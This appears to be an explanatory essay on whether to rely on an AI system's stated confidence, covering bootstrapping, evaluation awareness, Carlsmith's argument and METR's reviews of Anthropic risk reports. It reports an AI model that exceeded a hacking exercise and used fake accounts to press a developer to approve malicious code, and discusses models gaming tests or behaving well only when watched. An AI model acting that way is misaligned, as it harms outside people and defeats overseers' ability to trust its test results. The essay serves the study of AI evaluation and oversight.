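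Suppose a successful repair gains 1 unit, a failed one loses L units, and leaving the grid as it is counts as 0. Installing the repair is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 1/(1 + L).

| Cost of failure | Highest acceptable chance of error | Decision at 1% | Decision at 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 9.1% | Install | Install |
| 50 units | 2.0% | Install | Don't install |
| 200 units | 0.5% | Don't install | Don't install |

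The doubt changes the decision only if the loss from a failure is between about 19 and 99 times the gain from a success. Below that range the company can ignore the doubt, and above it even a true 99% chance of success is too low to justify going ahead.

### Why a system cannot vouch for its own record

The company could ask the system whether the case is like the ones in its record. Suppose the system replies that the case is familiar and states 99% confidence in that answer. The company would have to assume that the system is reliable in this case before it could treat the reply as support for the likeness premise.

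In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver named Roxanne who trusts her petrol gauge without evidence that it works. Whenever it reads "full", she notes both the reading and that the tank is full. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is always right, although she has never checked the tank any other way. Epistemologists call this reasoning bootstrapping. Vogel meant the story as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. If the gauge happens to be reliable, reliabilism seems to count her conclusion as knowledge.

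Stewart Cohen (2002), in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, argued that the trouble extends to any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. Requiring that we know this first would block Roxanne's reasoning, but it might leave us knowing nothing, since we would need another source to check the first one. Cohen explored a holistic solution, in which we gain knowledge from a source and knowledge of its reliability at the same time, as our beliefs come to support one another. James Van Cleve (2003) replied that we should accept some bootstrapping because the alternative is scepticism.

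Michael Titelbaum (2010) located the fault in what he called "no-lose" investigations, which cannot produce evidence against the conclusion. Roxanne's notes will agree with the gauge whether it works or not:

P(agreement | gauge works) = P(agreement | gauge is broken) = 1

By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is equally likely either way should not change her confidence. This diagnosis fits the AI case best, but it also shows how the two cases differ. An AI system can answer "unfamiliar", so its assurance may carry some information. How much depends on how often it would call an unfamiliar case familiar.

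Suppose the company starts with a 10% chance that the case is unfamiliar, and the system calls 95% of familiar cases familiar. If it also calls 80% of unfamiliar cases familiar, its assurance that this case is familiar lowers the chance that it is unfamiliar only from 10% to 8.6%. If it makes that mistake in only 10% of unfamiliar cases, the chance falls to 1.2%, and the chance that the repair fails falls from 4.9% to about 1.5%. Someone has to measure these error rates by testing the system on unfamiliar cases and checking the results independently, because the company can't get them by asking the system. Even then, the rates may not hold for a new kind of unfamiliar case.

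Van Cleve's reply doesn't help the company much. We may have to trust our eyesight without proof because every way of checking it uses the senses. But engineers can check an AI system's repair by reading the code or running it on a copy of the grid.

Bootstrapping is also a risk when a model helps to assess its own safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of the summer, assesses whether Claude models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and includes Claude's own review of that assessment. Such a review is useful when it finds a mistake that people can verify, but its approval is worth much less because a model with a hidden fault might also approve.

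### When a system may recognise a test

Unlike a petrol gauge, an AI system may detect signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario, and behave differently. Its test record would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use, even on identical tasks.

Suppose a system passes all 1,000 tests of its honesty. The 95% upper bound on its rate of dishonesty is then 0.3%. But if it recognised 950 of them as tests, and always behaves honestly when it recognises a test, only the other 50 give any information about its honesty elsewhere. The testers may not know which 50 those are, but with only 50 informative tests the bound rises to 5.8%.

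The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) warned in a March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report that evaluation awareness may weaken the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's August report lists as one of its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A recent incident shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network while leaving its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better,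 but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but if it came from awareness of the test, the better results are weak evidence of how the models will behave in real use.

Incentives can also change a system's reports. Developers reward models for high scores, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. Similarly, if companies start deploying whichever system reports the most confidence, training may favour high numbers over accurate ones. Relying on the calibration record would then help make it unreliable, as in the Lucas critique.

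### Carlsmith on safe and dangerous cases

In *Giving AIs Safe Motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how developers could be sure that a powerful AI system would turn down a real opportunity to escape human control. They can test it only where bad behaviour would do limited harm, but must then rely on it where bad behaviour could be catastrophic, and they may not get a second try. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Anyone who relies on a system's stated confidence in a high-stakes case faces the same gap between the cases they can test and the case they care about, although Carlsmith's problem concerns motives more than calibration.

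Carlsmith identifies five things that make the gap harder to cross:

- People may be unable to judge whether a system behaved well even in a safe test, for example because its actions were too complicated to follow.
- They may recognise bad behaviour and still fail to train it away.
- Some useful tests are impossible to run. Nobody can yet show a system a world in which someone has really cured cancer.
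- The system may be trying to defeat the tests.
- Developers do not understand how the system reaches its decisions.

There are also fewer safe ways to test systems as they improve. Even talking to a system that is extremely good at manipulating people could be dangerous.

Carlsmith still offers several reasons for optimism. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. And a system only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually encounters, not in every conceivable one.

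These examples succeed for reasons that may not apply to AI. We have seen a friend in many unguarded moments, and we know a lot about people in general. The moon landing relied on well-understood physics and on rehearsals, including a flight that took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. The spacecraft also had no way to behave better in rehearsal than in the real landing.

Carlsmith's more promising argument is that developers can study an AI system far more thoroughly than anyone can study a person. They can test it on a huge range of safe inputs, find out what triggers bad behaviour, and see how its behaviour changes across different kinds of safe situations. If the system is not trying to deceive them, these experiments are evidence about how it will behave in dangerous situations, much as calibration across many hospitals is evidence about calibration at the next one.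 The argument therefore depends heavily on ruling out deception by some other means, such as examining the system's internal workings. A first success in a dangerous situation would also be meaningful evidence, though Carlsmith points out that every new kind of dangerous situation is another first try.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report applies similar reasoning to real models. It claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The report combines this track record with other evidence, such as an alignment assessment of the current models. It also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

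Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report for METR in October 2026 (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would give a low estimate whether the risk was low or high, the estimate is weak evidence, for the same reason that Roxanne's notes are.

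A model too weak to cause a catastrophe and a model that would refuse to cause one will both have a history without catastrophes, so the record can't distinguish them. If the next model is much more capable, only the refusal would still offer protection. The two models that always forecast 50% posed the same difficulty.

METR's earlier agreements with Anthropic had a similar basis. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In May 2026, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and relied instead on other signs that the model could not do such work. These agreements are not independent confirmations that Anthropic's models are safe, because they all depend partly on the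 models' limited capabilities.

That condition may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The danger from automated research is different from misalignment, though greater capability tends to increase both.

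### The case for relying on the system anyway

Human experts face the same problem. Economists had excellent records in 2019, and nearly all of them missed the inflation of 2021. A surgeon attempting an operation for the first time has no record of performing it. People are also poor at stating probabilities without training. In May, METR criticized Anthropic for relying on a survey of its staff, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It would be inconsistent to reject an AI system because its record might not apply and then follow a human whose record might not apply either.

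Refusing to rely on the system can also cause harm. So far the example has given leaving the grid alone a value of 0, but the attackers may strike again. If waiting loses 2 units and a failed repair loses 50, the highest acceptable chance of error rises from 2.0% to 3/51, or 5.9%. The company should then install the repair despite the 4.9% chance of error. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough, contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is just one of the options. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The paper uses this reasoning to argue for taking AI risk seriously, but it also applies to the risks of not using AI.

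A user may also only need to know which adviser is better. Suppose the system's repair has a 99% chance of working if the case is familiar and a 60% chance if it is not. Human engineers could write a different repair, with chances of 90% and 80%.

| Chance that the case is unfamiliar | AI system's repair works | Engineers' repair works |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| 31% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
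| 50% | 79.5% | 85.0% |

The company should prefer the system's repair unless it thinks the chance that the case is unfamiliar is above about 31%. It doesn't need to estimate that chance precisely.

This argument still needs evidence about how the advisers compare in unfamiliar cases. Similar forecasters tend to keep their rankings, but households overtook professional economists when inflation rose. An engineer and an AI system are probably less alike than two economists. Even the better adviser may not be reliable enough to follow. If waiting costs nothing and a failure costs 50 units, the company should install neither repair.

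### What could strengthen the warrant

The most direct test is to withhold whole regimes during development and see whether the system's confidence stays accurate in them. Sun and colleagues did this for weather by removing every strong cyclone from a model's training data, and found a weakness that was not visible in its ordinary record. For the grid system, testers could withhold all cases of one type of attack, then repeat this with other types. Thousands of questions about a single withheld type would still be only one test of how the system handles a new type.

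The developer should not see the withheld cases in advance, since it might adjust the system to suit them. In August 2026 the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results, though Google remained part of the chain of trust and nobody published a safety score. A model can still recognise a test when its developer hasn't seen the cases, so testers also need cases that closely resemble real use.

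Independent checks help most when they fail for different reasons than the system does. In the main example, 0.9 percentage points of the 4.9% chance of error come from familiar cases and 4 from unfamiliar ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of both kinds of error would reduce the total to about 1%. A second AI system with similar training might catch 80% of the familiar errors but only 20% of the unfamiliar ones, which would leave 3.4%.

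An outside evaluator also needs enough access and the freedom to publish what it finds. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more of the company's private data. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgement partly on trust, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

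The company can also run the repair in stages, first on a copy of the grid, then on one substation at night, and only then across the region. A failure at an early stage does little damage and shows that the 99% was too high. Success is weaker evidence that the 99% was right, because some faults appear only when hundreds of substations interact, and a deceptive system could behave well until the last stage. So each stage should resemble the next as closely as safety allows, and engineers should keep the repair reversible for as long as they can.

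An assessment is more useful if it specifies when it will stop applying. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report extended its conclusion to future models, but only within a defined scope. If low risk depends on a model being unable to do something, developers can test for that ability regularly and withdraw the assessment once the model has it, without waiting for a harmful outcome to show that the old record no longer applies.
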